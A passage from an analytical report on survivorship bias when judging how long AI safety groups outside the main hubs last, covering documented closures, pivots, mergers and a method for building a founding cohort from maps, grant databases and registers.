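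For Europe, the most promising starting point is a map published in 2023 by the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which researchers and organisers launched that April to connect scattered communities. The map showed cities where people were working on AI safety, with green markers for groups and blue ones for individual researchers or smaller groups. An assessor could find out what became of the group behind each green marker. ENAIS placed the markers before anyone knew which groups would last, so groups that later failed were as likely to be on the map as groups of similar size that succeeded.

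The proviso matters because the blue markers mix small groups with individuals, and small groups may well be the most likely to close. ENAIS called the map incomplete and invited readers to add to it. If people have edited it since 2023, it may include later groups and lack some earlier ones, so the assessor would need an archived copy.

A dated map also over-represents groups that last. If ten groups start in a region every year, and five of them last one year while the other five last ten, then after a decade a map made on any given day would show about five short-lived groups and 50 long-lived ones. Long-lived groups would make up 91 per cent of the map but only half of the groups founded. An assessor who followed the mapped groups forward would still find closures that a hindsight list leaves out, but would greatly overestimate how long groups in the region last. Correcting for this requires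 each group's start date and some record of the groups that opened and closed between maps.

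## Closures, and why many are never written up

A directory can show that a group has closed, but it seldom shows why. To learn why, an assessor needs an account from someone who worked there, and few closed AI safety groups have left one. Two that did, both outside the hubs, are AI Safety Support in Australia and RAISE, a course project that a student started in the Netherlands.

### AI Safety Support

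AI Safety Support helped newcomers to the field, especially those without contacts in it. It talked them through their options, sent out a newsletter, offered free health coaching and ran a Slack workspace for people interested in AI alignment. It also acted as a fiscal sponsor, handling grants for projects that had no legal entity of their own.

The group's organiser announced an "indefinite pause" in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The group had been inactive for a while, but the organiser didn't say since when, so even this announced closure has no exact date. The organiser wrote that lack of money was only part of the reason, and that if the announcement had to wait for a longer explanation, the explanation would probably never appear.

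The organiser confirmed burnout and a lack of funds only when readers asked in the comments. AI Safety Support had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, and ran out of money while waiting for a decision. By then the organiser no longer wanted to be in charge when the next grant ran out, even if this one came through in full. A few days after the announcement, the organiser learned that the decision had taken so long because the fund was itself short of money. Some weeks earlier, a private donor who could have paid for a whole year had hesitated, assuming that the fund had plenty of money and hadn't decided because it had doubts about the group.

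Another commenter blamed the closure entirely on lack of funding, but according to the organiser, a grant at that point would have come too late. An assessor who read only the commenter's explanation would conclude that a grant would have saved the group.

After the closure, the Australian charity behind the organisation, AI Safety Support Ltd, continued to support several other projects, and the Slack workspace stayed open. Someone who checked the charity's legal status would conclude that the organisation had survived, although the work newcomers knew it for had stopped.

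### RAISE

RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence) is the 2017 course project that AI Watch still lists. In *RAISE post-mortem*, its founder describes starting it as a bachelor's student with 10 to 15 spare hours a week, no dedicated co-founder, no connections to funders and perhaps 20 acquaintances in the Netherlands interested in such questions.

More than 80 volunteers signed up to write the online course, but most didn't turn up consistently, so RAISE gradually began paying people instead. Donations covered about one full-time worker on a low wage, and the project never had more than two months of funding. The founder spent nearly all their time on overheads and couldn't review much of what others wrote. After about a year the team moved into the EA Hotel, which gave free lodging to people working on such projects. The team grew to about four full-time workers and soon had a basic version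 of the course.

The RAISE team tested its course in April 2019 and found no positive effect. In *Our plan for 2019-2020*, it blamed the small number of participants and the lack of a knowledge test before the course, which a funder's one-month deadline had made almost impossible. A large AI safety research organisation, which asked the founder not to name it, stopped its experimental funding of the project, and the Long-Term Future Fund refused a grant. At the start of June the team announced that it would drop the course and become a consultancy on how people enter the field. A grantmaker whose advice had prompted this change replied publicly that the plan was almost the opposite of that advice. RAISE stopped operating the same month. The founder cited running out of money, a feeling that the project had become less important, and tiredness.

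Others explained the closure differently. Leong (2019) wrote in the forum post *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* that the project had shut down because its trial showed no significant improvement. A commenter, Habryka, replied that his own doubts were mostly about the team, who seemed to have no experience of alignment research and to lack the technical background they were trying to teach. In November 2021, the founder added a new explanation to the top of the post-mortem. A course run from Cambridge was doing well, and the founder thought the main difference was that it used existing readings, whereas RAISE had written its own. The founder was "honestly perplexed" that nobody had thought of it.

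These explanations are little help in judging whether the Netherlands was a poor place to start, because most of them would apply to a student in any city. The exception is the founder's thin network, since a student in Berkeley or Oxford would probably have met funders and researchers sooner. The 2021 note also shows a limit of post-mortems. The founder could identify what may have been the main mistake only after seeing a similar project do it differently, more than two years after RAISE closed.

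After RAISE closed, its course material stayed online for others to use, its Facebook group became a place to discuss training for the field, and Robert Miles, who had joined as a lecturer, won his own grant to continue making educational material.

### Continental Europe and Asia in 2025 and 2026

RAISE is an old case. For 2025 and 2026, the only evidence on closures in continental Europe is one general web search, which found a transfer and no confirmed closures. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that a new body called Arq would carry on the AI work the think tank had built up over two years. The search was only in English, did not go country by country and did not include Asia, so the number of AI safety groups that closed in either region in those years is unknown.

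Finding no reported closures in a region is poor evidence that all its groups survived. If a region had 20 groups at the start of 2025, and each closed at the 6.8 per cent a year found by following McAleese's 2022 list forward, roughly two or three would have closed within two years. The chance that none did would be about 6 per cent. Small volunteer groups may well close faster than the groups on that list. An organiser in Warsaw or Seoul who closes a group will probably tell the members in their own language, in a chat that search engines don't cover.

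### The Center for AI Policy and Arkose

Two closures with ties to the United States are better documented. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws and shut down in 2025 after about two years. A former staff member then published a long account of its work. Its team held over 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings, and congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills. The writer says "we don't really know" whether this had any effect on AI risk.

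The immediate cause was lack of money, for which the writer gives three explanations. First, the organisation made mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked a clear direction, and two founding team members left early. Second, funders set a very high bar for advocacy because lobbying can backfire. Third, many funders come from research and may prefer to fund it. The writer at first believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. Several people who knew the funders read drafts or talked to the writer and pointed to the organisation's own failings, which the final version gives more weight. The writer had little to do with fundraising, and the account is partly an argument for donating to similar groups. But it includes admissions that a fundraising appeal would leave out.

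Arkose held one-to-one calls with experienced machine learning researchers to interest them in AI safety. It made 311 such calls between December 2023 and June 2025 and then closed for lack of funding. It reported that 78 per cent of participants said the call had accelerated their involvement in the field, but only 52 per cent of participants had given feedback. If the calls had no such effect on the rest, the true share would be about 41 per cent.

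Arkose is hard to assign to a country because, going by its founder, it belongs to the San Francisco Bay Area, but going by its last director, it probably belongs to Britain. Its funding application on a donation platform lists its founder as Vael Gates, a former postdoctoral researcher at Stanford who worked on Pacific time. By the end its director was Victoria Brook, who worked on Greenwich time, which made it harder to book calls with researchers in the United States. Brook had studied at the University of Edinburgh and worked for an AI safety group in the city.

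Arkose's application contains far more information for an assessor than its brief closing notice. The group needed about $25,000 a month. A grant of $683,000 in 2023 was due to run out in May or June 2025, and the reply rate to its unsolicited emails had fallen from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent since the change of director. The application also lists three ways the project could fail, including that funders might find the model below their bar even if the team ran it well. Staff wrote the application while they still hoped to continue, and it remained available after the closure because the platform keeps old pages.

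These cases don't suggest that location decides how well people document a closure. RAISE began in the Netherlands, and its founder was at least as candid about mistakes as the Washington writer. Arkose, which had its roots in California, published a closing notice with little explanation. Size may matter somewhat, since the Center for AI Policy had a team and a burnt-out organiser works alone. The kind of staff probably matters more, because the Washington writer had written reports for a living and had a case to make to donors, and Arkose had collected figures on its calls because funders wanted them. A volunteer group that teaches an evening course has neither a report writer nor a funder asking for statistics.

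All four groups also belonged to a community that discusses its projects in English on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Their accounts came to light that way, so these four cases can't show whether forum membership makes a write-up more likely. A test would need to include closed groups that left no account.

### Why founders stay silent

Before FTX collapsed in 2022, an Effective Altruism Forum user wrote that most people they knew of who had started ambitious projects in the movement were doing well, and gave FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as an example. The user asked whether failure was less likely than people thought or whether the failures were out of sight. Several people pointed to post-mortems that were already published. Others described failures that readers could hardly have found elsewhere.

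One person wrote that they had failed a few times and that their instinct was not to post the comment, in case it made another failure more likely. They also suspected "really strong survivorship bias" in what others had noticed. Another person had launched an association to improve the safety of recommender systems, which choose what people see online. They had been its only developer, had burnt out and were only now recovering. The comment doesn't name the association or its country, so an assessor looking for closed AI safety groups in Europe couldn't tell whether to count it.

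The first obstacle is finding someone to write a post-mortem. When AI Safety Support stopped, the person who knew most about it was exhausted. The founder of RAISE wrote its post-mortem two weeks into a new job at a Dutch bank. Larger organisations have other employees who might write one, but they need new jobs too once the grants end.

A founder who has time to write about a closure may still fear that doing so will hurt later funding applications. The donor who held back from AI Safety Support knew only that another funder had not yet said yes, and took that as a bad sign. An outright refusal would presumably have been a worse one, so a founder who hopes to raise money again has reason to keep refusals quiet. The risk may be smaller than founders think. Under the RAISE post-mortem, a reader who had opposed some of the project's plans wrote that the account had made them excited to see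 what the founder did next. But that is weak evidence, because a reader who thought less of the founder had little reason to say so.

Some founders don't think of their project as a failure. A co-founder of Raising for Effective Giving, which raised money for charities from poker players, described it in the thread as mediocre, although it had brought in $25 million. The co-founder could not admit this while running it, and a successor closed it. An organiser whose AI safety group draws six people a month may also keep going for years without admitting that it is mediocre, and when it stops there seems to be nothing to explain.

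Other people's privacy also limits what a writer can say. The Washington account mentions two founding team members who left early but mostly omits their reasons, because the writer felt unable to speak for them and doubted that discussing the differences publicly would help. If conflict between colleagues is a common cause of closure, published accounts will understate it. RAISE left its funder's name out of its post-mortem at the funder's request. Outsiders can be reluctant too, and one evaluator who looked into what had become of a fund's grantees kept his verdicts private.

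Founders often can't explain a closure because their funders never explained the refusal. Arkose applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and received very little feedback, often none. Its staff could only guess that funders worried about putting off senior researchers with a poor first call. Funders may have good reasons for saying so little, since a published refusal could deter other donors. They don't always publish the grants they make either, and some warn that they may leave political advocacy out of their public lists, according to the Washington account. The Long-Term Future Fund, which refused RAISE and kept AI Safety Support waiting, is now closing, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Its managers are stepping back, and what they remember about unsuccessful applicants may become harder to find.

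An organisation that supports many projects can report failures with less embarrassment because it needn't name the projects. A reply in the thread gave such figures for Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found charities and was then starting about five a year. One in five shut down within 24 months without significant impact, and two in five stayed small or had unclear cost-effectiveness. Independent founders in Lisbon or Jakarta have no such organisation to report their failures.

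These obstacles also affect which causes of closure people read about. All four groups described here blamed a lack of money, at least in part. They all depended on grants, and a former employee or founder can blame a funder more comfortably than a colleague. But CalEA expects new local groups to close because local interest is weak or a capable leader moves away, and groups that close for these reasons are unlikely to publish a post-mortem. A reader who relied on published accounts would therefore probably think money matters more, and local demand less, than they really do.

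### The same problem in research

Scientists face a similar choice when they get a null result, one in which the data don't support the hypothesis. Leaving such results unpublished is known as the file drawer problem, and researchers have measured it.

In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits could study publication bias because they had a complete list of studies to start from. A programme funded by the US National Science Foundation lets researchers propose experiments to run within surveys of representative samples of Americans. Reviewers choose among the proposals, and the same survey firm runs nearly all the experiments, so poor quality alone doesn't explain why a study went unpublished. The programme's archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for a paper on each one and emailed the researchers behind more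 than 100 studies for which they found none. They ended up with 221 studies for which they knew both the results and whether they had been published.

Of these studies, 41 per cent had strong results, with the tests supporting all or most of the hypotheses. Another 37 per cent had mixed results and 22 per cent had null results. Roughly 60 per cent of the strong studies were published, compared with half of the mixed ones and only 20 per cent of the null ones. The gap arose before any journal was involved, because researchers never wrote up 65 per cent of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to the chance of publication.

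If a strong result counts as a success, 41 per cent of the full cohort succeeded. Based on the rounded shares above, about 52 per cent of the published studies did, so someone who read only those would overstate the success rate by about 11 percentage points.

Researchers' reasons for not writing up null results resemble those of founders. Franco and colleagues sorted detailed replies from 26 researchers who had found null results and written no paper. Fifteen gave up because they thought nobody would publish the result, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other work. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Their equivalent among AI safety groups would be a founder who fails in one city, succeeds in another and writes only about the second.

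The habit of leaving null results unwritten can weaken. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) examined later projects from the same programme and found that researchers still did this, but much less often than in the previous decade, when many scientists had begun to press for openness about failed tests. The change isn't general, though. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) found strong selection for significant results across political science. Goodwill doesn't seem to be enough either. In *The state of null results*, a survey of over 11,000 researchers, 98 per cent saw value in sharing negative results, yet few such papers appear.

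*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) tracked hypotheses that economists had publicly registered before running randomised trials. Eight or nine years later, 58 per cent had no available result. The team then ran a trial of ways to get the researchers to report. Emailing them an empty report form didn't increase the share of hypotheses with a result. Sending a form already filled in with what the team had found, for the researchers to correct and complete, raised the share by about 6 points. Adding an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500 made no further difference. For about half of the hypotheses whose missing results the researchers explained, there was nothing to report, because the programme under study had failed or never started or because there were no data.

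Of the economists' results already available, 64 per cent were null, and the newly recovered ones had the same mix. The gap between visible and missing cases in the survivorship bias formula was therefore close to zero, so even a very large number of missing results may have caused little error. However, the team recovered only a small part of what was missing, and the rest could look different. An economist whose trial finds nothing also keeps a job and a salary, while a founder whose group fails usually loses both, so silence is more likely to be a sign of failure among AI safety groups than among economists.

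## Groups that changed purpose, merged, moved or went dormant

Groups that neither closed nor carried on as before are hard to count, as are closed groups that left no account. A shared office in Belgrade changed its name within a year of opening. A larger company bought a start-up in Zurich. A company in Prague that appears in counts of AI safety groups now builds drones. An assessor who can only label groups "alive" or "closed" will probably misjudge all three.

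### Five fates besides survival and closure

| Fate | Test | What a simple count records |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | The organisation is active, but less than half of its staff time goes to AI safety | A surviving safety group |
| Merger or takeover | Another organisation now owns the group or employs its team | A closure if the old name disappears, a survivor if the old website stays up |
| Renaming or splitting | The same people, or some of them, do the same work under a new name | One closure and one founding, or a founding with no history |
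| Relocation | More than half of the safety staff now live in a hub | A local survivor, or a hub group with no link to the region |
| Dormancy | The name, website or registration remains, but the group has done no work for 12 months | A survivor |

These fates may be more common than outright closure, at least among prominent organisations, since the 2026 dataset on the field's history lists eleven changes of focus and only three closures. Not every change of focus is a pivot in the sense used here. MIRI's turn to policy and outreach, for example, kept it within AI safety.

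Another invented cohort shows how the miscounts add up. Founders start 20 groups. Some years later, six still do AI safety work under their first name, two do it under a new name, one does it inside a company that bought it, and one does it from London. Three have pivoted, three are dormant and four have closed. An assessor who looks up the 20 original names finds 13 working websites and reports 65 per cent survival. If the assessor then adds the two renamed groups from a current directory, mistaking them for new ones, the figure rises to 68 per cent (15 of 22). Only 10 of the 20 groups, or 50 per cent, still do AI safety work. The assessor has wrongly counted the three pivoted and three dormant groups.

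### A takeover in Zurich and a split in France

Three founders started Lakera in 2021. It sells software that protects AI systems from attacks such as prompt injection, in which hostile text makes a language model ignore its instructions. On 16 September 2025 the cyber security company Check Point (2025) announced an agreement to buy Lakera, and *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation* reports that the sale went through. The companies did not disclose the price, but Ynet's *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives an estimate of $300 million.

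The 2025 table of technical AI safety groups lists Lakera as active, which was correct when its compiler finished it, in the same month that Check Point announced it was acquiring the company. Someone who updates the table by looking for an independent company called Lakera may record it as closed, although Check Point planned to build its global centre for AI security around the team.

ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* calls Lakera's two main products Lakera Red and Lakera Guard. The matching sentence in the copy of the announcement on Check Point's website calls them Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security, so Check Point seems to have changed the names afterwards. An assessor who relied on that copy would not learn the products' names before the sale.

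Lakera also shows why the relocation test is based on where staff live. The company had headquarters in both Zurich and San Francisco, so its address doesn't establish whether it was a non-hub group. According to Ynet, Check Point plans to put its AI research hub in Zurich, which suggests that the takeover didn't move the work to California. A count of staff in each city would be better evidence.

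Splits can make existing work look new. CeSIA, the French policy group, branched off from the student-founded association EffiSciences and started with people and contacts from there. The 2025 count dates CeSIA to 2024, so an assessor who relies on that date will see an organisation that grew from nothing to five staff within a year. If EffiSciences gave up its own AI safety work at the same time, the assessor might also record a pivot there, although the work had only moved. A fair record would list one attempt, which began when EffiSciences took up AI safety and continued in CeSIA.

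### A coding rule

Two people judging the same group should reach the same answer, so they need a rule that leaves little room for personal impressions. They can apply the following rule using only public pages and a few emails.

1. Write down what counts as AI safety work, and choose a date on which to judge every group, such as 1 October 2026.
2. Include a group in the founding cohort only if at least half of its staff time went to AI safety over some two consecutive calendar years, or over its whole life if that was shorter. If staff time is unknown, use its published output and events instead. Date the group from the start of that period.
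3. Follow the people and the work through any change of name or owner, and keep the original founding date.
4. Look for a dated sign of work in the 12 months before the chosen date. If there is none, ask the organisers. Code the group as closed if they say it has ended, dormant if they say it has merely stopped for now, and unknown if they don't reply.
5. If the group is active, apply the half test again to those 12 months. Below half, code it as a pivot. For a team inside a larger company, count only that team.
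6. Record separately whether most of the safety staff live in a hub.

The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and an assessor should check whether the results change much at a quarter. The definition in the first step can matter more. The 2025 count lists three AI safety staff at Lakera, while Ynet puts the whole company at about 70 people. On those numbers, about 4 per cent of Lakera's staff worked on AI safety, so it would never have entered the cohort. If the definition includes all work that stops attackers from manipulating AI systems, nearly the whole company qualifies. An assessor who chose the definition after hearing about the $300 million could count Lakera as a European success or leave it out.

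### Belgrade AI Safety

The Serbian office began with three months of funding from one donor, according to *AI Safety Hub Serbia Soft Launch*. It offered researchers a place to work near the EU, with priority for people from countries such as Russia and China, who could enter Serbia without a visa. The founder, Dušan Nešić, announced the full opening in October 2023. Tenants would pay €150 a month, about half the usual price in the city (Nešić, 2023, *AI Safety Hub Serbia Official Opening*).

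About ten months later the office had become Belgrade AI Safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers* (2024), the office's page on a donation platform, has the old name in its title and the new one in its text. Without a page like this, an assessor could easily record one Serbian group closing in 2024 after less than a year and another opening in the same city. Under the rule, this is one group, founded in 2023. It easily passes the half test because the office existed to house AI safety researchers, though the local effective altruism group also met there.

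Nešić had hoped to have about five people in the office at any time. By the summer of 2024, one researcher was working there on most days, a handful of others had visited for between a week and a few months, and a team drafting an AI safety law for Serbia met there about once a month. Two planned events had fallen through. The rent money had run out, and Nešić was covering the gap himself. The office cost only about €550 a month with utilities, but there was no money for staff, and volunteers could spare a few hours a month. One donor, Austin Chen, gave another $1,100 but worried that small grants might keep the office open without being enough to make it useful.

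The rule would code Belgrade AI Safety as active under a new name at the end of 2024. For October 2026, the right code is "unknown" until somebody emails Nešić. The organisers last commented on the Manifund page in mid-2024. The Manifund account that received a $5,000 donation for the office shows a withdrawal of $7,173 in about mid-2025, but not what the money paid for. This isn't evidence of work in the past 12 months, but it isn't good evidence of dormancy either, since organisers have little reason to update a fundraising page once they stop raising money there.

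The office is also hard to classify as active or dormant. Nešić listed "keep existing" among its next steps, because one of its purposes was to be ready if a crisis forced researchers to leave their countries. He thought that if it had been open in 2022, Russian and Ukrainian researchers could have gathered there while they looked for something more permanent. An office kept as a refuge serves part of its purpose even when empty. An assessor could accept this only if somebody still paid the rent and answered enquiries, since otherwise any dormant group could claim to be on standby.

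In the same Manifund discussion, Nešić mentions that Fixed Point, an EU workspace he had compared with his own, had recently had to close. He gives no reason, and the remark would be easy to miss because it takes up half a sentence in a reply about funding.

The Belgrade office was easy to code because it had a clear purpose and a founder who answered questions in public. The WhatsApp community in Jakarta would be harder because its only record of activity is in private messages. An assessor would have to ask a member when people last met or studied together.

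### GoodAI

GoodAI in Prague, which the 2025 table lists as active with five staff, is harder still.

GoodAI's recent work has little to do with AI safety. In November 2025 its founder announced that GoodAI would spin out a company, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, to sell autonomous drones that can fly indoors without a pilot or GPS. Rosa (2025), in *Prometheus*, describes how four engineers built two prototypes in four months. A language model decides what a drone should do, and separate software carries out its commands. GoodAI (2026) reported that by June 2026 the team had a second version and was looking for fire brigades and industrial firms to test it. Both research scientists on the company's team page are working on the drones.

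GoodAI presents another of its drone products, Groundstation, under the heading "Safety as a Human Right", where "safety" means crime prevention and search and rescue. An assessor who scored organisations by searching for the word "safety" could mistake this for AI safety work.

Under the rule, GoodAI is not an AI safety group today. It pivoted only if it once worked mainly on AI safety, which is doubtful. Marek Rosa founded it in 2014 with $10 million of his own money to build general artificial intelligence. Only one of the 14 entries in the history on GoodAI's website is about AI safety. That entry, from January 2018, is about a round of the company's prize contest, the General AI Challenge, on how to avoid a harmful race to develop AI. The others are about learning systems, games, grants, conferences and the growth of the team.

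Whether GoodAI enters the cohort depends on the period used. One of the two 2018 entries in its history is on AI safety, which is exactly half, so under a single-year rule GoodAI would have entered in 2018 and would now count as a pivot. Under the two-year rule it never enters, because the share is one in three for both 2017–2018 and 2018–2019. A company's list of its own milestones is also a poor measure of staff time, since several people may have worked on AI safety for years without producing an entry. Whoever put GoodAI on the 2022 list may have known about such work. Staff records or a talk with a former employee would be better evidence than the website.

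The classification of GoodAI affects the closure rate of 6.8 per cent a year calculated earlier from the 2022 list, which counted it as a survivor. If GoodAI had pivoted by 2025, the list lost 5 of its 21 groups in three years, or 8.7 per cent a year. If it was never an AI safety group, the loss is 4 out of 20, or 7.2 per cent a year. The change is much larger for continental Europe, where the only other group on the list was the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group. Survival there is two out of two if GoodAI survived, one out of two if it pivoted, and one out of one if it was never an AI safety group.

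### Whether a pivot is a failure

A pivot to other work looks like a failure to a donor who paid for AI safety research in a city, because the research has stopped even though the organisation still pays salaries. A founder who wants to know whether an AI safety group can last in that city should also count the pivot as a failure.

The case against calling it a failure is that people keep what they have learned. A researcher who spent three years on AI safety may bring its concerns to a product team, or return to the field later. Methods can carry over too. Rosa writes that the drones grew out of years of GoodAI's research on language-model agents, groups of cooperating agents, and simulation. This is good evidence that the company's research survived its change of direction, but poor evidence of a benefit to AI safety, because the methods he lists are general ones for building capable agents.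 The possible uses he gives for the drones include defence as well as rescue and inspection, and some people in AI safety would count autonomous military drones as a step backwards.

Lakera's takeover is a stronger example of work carrying over, at least if AI safety is defined to include what Lakera does. The team still protects AI systems from attack, and its new owner has over 100,000 customer organisations. Co-founder David Haber said the sale would let them "accelerate and scale our mission globally". Founders often say this when they sell, and the new owner may prioritise its corporate customers over research that outsiders can use. An assessor could check by comparing the research the team published in the two years before the sale with what it published in the two years after.

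Much of the disagreement comes from confusing what happened to a group with what happened to its people. In Belgrade, one researcher who used the office for a few months was later in the hiring process at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation. Another went on to a fellowship with PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into the field. Those two careers still count if the office turns out to be dormant, but it doesn't deserve full credit for them because both people were already working on AI safety when they arrived.

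An assessor can separate the loss of a group from the loss of its researchers by coding a pivot as the end of the attempt, then checking where each person who did the safety work works two years after the pivot. In the formula for the overstatement, a pivoted group belongs with the closed groups, and whatever it achieved before the change counts towards their success rate, d. If four of five former safety researchers have moved to other AI safety organisations, the field has lost the group but kept most of its researchers, whereas if all five now work on drones, it has lost the researchers too.

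## Building a sample that includes the failures

An assessor must know that a group existed before recording what became of it. Directories compiled today omit most groups that have closed, so the assessor has to build the sample from records made when the groups began.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Fix the place, the period and the kind of group. One possible choice is local communities, research groups and policy organisations that started in continental Europe between January 2020 and December 2022. A period that ended more than three years ago gives every group some time to fail.
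2. Take names only from records made within a year of a group's start. Later records can help to show what became of a group, but they must not add new names. A grant in 2025 to a group that began in 2022 shows that the group lasted three years, so a list of such grants is partly a list of survivors.
3. Write down the outcome rule and the date of judgement before looking up any group, and publish both. If the cohort spans several years, also judge each group at the same age, such as three years after it started. Otherwise the groups from 2020 will have had two more years than those from 2022 to close, and two more years to place people in jobs.
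4. Trace every name with the same effort. The assessor could check the group's website, then archived copies of it, then the public register, then email the founder twice, and finally ask someone who worked with the group. An assessor who gives up early on hard cases will mostly leave failures untraced, because a working group is more likely to answer.
5. Publish how many names came from each source and what share of them nobody could trace.

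Assessors have to set the outcome rule early because fair-minded people can judge the same group differently. *Communities*, AISafety.com's directory of local and online groups, describes AI Safety Tokyo as "very active" and mentions its monthly study group. CalEA treated Japan as a weak case. Both may be right, since a group can meet every month and still lack full-time staff or fail to place people in jobs. An assessor who chose the rule after reading about Tokyo could count the group as a success or a failure.

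### What funders' lists include

Funders record projects before anyone knows how they will turn out, so their grant lists are a good place to start. Some also record what each project was for. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists 21 grantees who shared $875,150. One received $17,900 for a two-day workshop on AI governance careers for Europeans in the effective altruism movement, which he had proposed with collaborators from the movement's Zurich group. The report includes the workshop's goals, so an assessor could compare them with the results. Most of the other grantees were individuals who wanted to do research or study, so few of the 21 would belong in a sample of groups.

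EA Funds later shortened its grant records. Fund managers had previously published their reasoning, but this took too much of their time. When EA Funds launched its *Grants Database*, it said each entry gave the fund, the grantee, the amount and a summary of the project. The database holds 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025 across all the organisation's funds, and anyone can download it as a spreadsheet. It has no country field, so an assessor looking for groups in Europe or Asia has to read the summaries, which would take about 27 hours at a minute each.

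Some grants never reach the database. EA Funds made public reports optional because several people had said that fear of one kept them from applying. An established organisation that asks for privacy may slightly reduce its chance of a grant, but for an individual or a new organisation the choice very rarely matters. The policy therefore makes it easier for new organisations to stay out of the database than for established ones, and a founding cohort needs to include the new ones.

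Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million in a reporting period that ended in April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked for their grants not to be reported publicly. These private grants made up about 16 per cent of the grants and 12 per cent of the money. They averaged about $27,000, compared with $39,000 for the public ones.

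These gaps probably bias the sample less than unreported failures do, because applicants choose privacy before they know how the project will go. But privacy and failure are still somewhat related. EA Funds mentions people who worry that a public report could hurt their job prospects, and founders who doubt their own project have more reason to worry.

A project can also be missing because its money came from elsewhere. In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended two further grants that the charity overseeing the fund didn't approve, and private donors paid for both. In its *May 2021* (2021) report, the fund says it can refer applicants to private donors, who don't have to report their grants publicly. A missing entry therefore doesn't show that a project had no money or never started.

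The Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants, and EA Funds will keep using the database for the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund plans to leave private grants out of the database but include them in the totals of its regular reports. Anyone assessing groups founded from late 2026 onwards should therefore be able to learn how many of the new fund's grants are missing from the database, but not who received them.

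According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving publishes the "vast majority" of its grants but leaves out a few that could put a grantee at risk or make the work much less effective. It sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the project, and some entries combine several similar grants. *Our process for publishing grant pages*, an earlier version of the policy from when the funder was called Open Philanthropy, gives the example of grants under its university organiser fellowship, which it might put on a single page. One page could therefore cover grants to many student groups.

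Coefficient Giving's entries have also become less informative. It briefly summarised most grants from 2012 to mid-2025 and then stopped. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the older data, has fields for the grant, organisation, focus area, amount and date, but not location or outcome.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, publishes its recommendations after each round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) lists 89 organisations for that year. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warns that it omits some recommendations and that Tallinn may not complete some of those it includes. Some of the money also depends on other donors. The $706,000 recommended for the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague included a $306,000 pledge to match outside donations. An assessor who wants to know what a group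 cost should ask the group how much of the recommended money it received.

This list is a poor source of names for a founding cohort. The Prague group was already on a 2022 list of the field, so its appearance in 2025 shows mainly that it had survived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says applicants must first win a smaller advance grant to be guaranteed consideration in the 2026 round. That requirement filters out some of the weakest projects before the main list is drawn up.

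Manifund shows more than the others because anyone can post a project there and ask for donations. When it launched its grant programme, Manifund promised to publish each grant's recipient, its amount and the donor's reasons, and advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. It also keeps pages for projects that raised nothing. A June 2025 copy of its *Long-Term Future Fund* page, which gathers projects tagged for that fund, lists 13 unfunded projects, including a plan to hire policy staff before the AI summit in France.

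An unfunded project may still have gone ahead. One of the 13 has "[FUNDED]" in its title, presumably because the money came from another donor. Another has only the number 1 as its title and description, and should not count as an attempt.

### Maps, announcements and programme cohorts

A dated copy of a map or directory includes groups that never had a grant. The version of *Communities* last updated on 30 March 2026 lists more than 20 groups in continental Europe and Asia, from Frankfurt and Delft to Vietnam and Moscow, and rates them all "active" or "very active". A researcher in 2029 could check which of them had lasted.

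The directory gives no founding dates, but comparing copies made at different times can give rough ones. A group missing from a January 2022 copy but present in a January 2023 copy probably started during that year, though a compiler may only have noticed it then. A group that opened and closed between two copies will appear in neither, so more frequent copies miss fewer groups. The Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages, may have some that the site's owners no longer keep.

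Founding announcements come even earlier in a group's life. ENAIS, the European network, was a group of volunteers when it announced itself in 2023, and it hoped to create paid positions once it had funding. A list of grants from that spring would have missed it. The announcement gives a date and names nine people an assessor could contact. But it was a forum post in English, and an organiser who recruits through a university mailing list in Hungarian has no need to write one.

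Announcements also include plans that came to nothing. An assessor should put a group in the cohort only if it held an event, took on a member or produced some work, and should count the rest separately. Adding them to the cohort would make closure look much more common.

Programmes that train or launch groups in batches provide a cleaner list, since everyone starts together and the staff have contact details. AI Safety Collab, for example, signs up local organisers for each round of its course, so a list from one round would include organisers who later found no participants. The closure figures for Charity Entrepreneurship's start-ups came from a list of this kind. However, programmes select and support their groups, so these may last longer than groups that people start alone.

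Event attendee lists and network member lists are mainly useful for finding people to ask. They are also the most private source. ENAIS let people who joined its database choose to be visible only to other members, and an assessor who copied those names into a public spreadsheet would override that choice.

### What company and association registers record

A group with a legal form may leave a record when it ends, even if its founder writes nothing about it. Registers differ in what they cover and what the public can see.

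| Register | What it records | What the public can search | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech public register | Companies and associations, their officers, and the dates of entry and deletion | Free, including past entries and filed documents | Informal groups, and projects inside a larger association |
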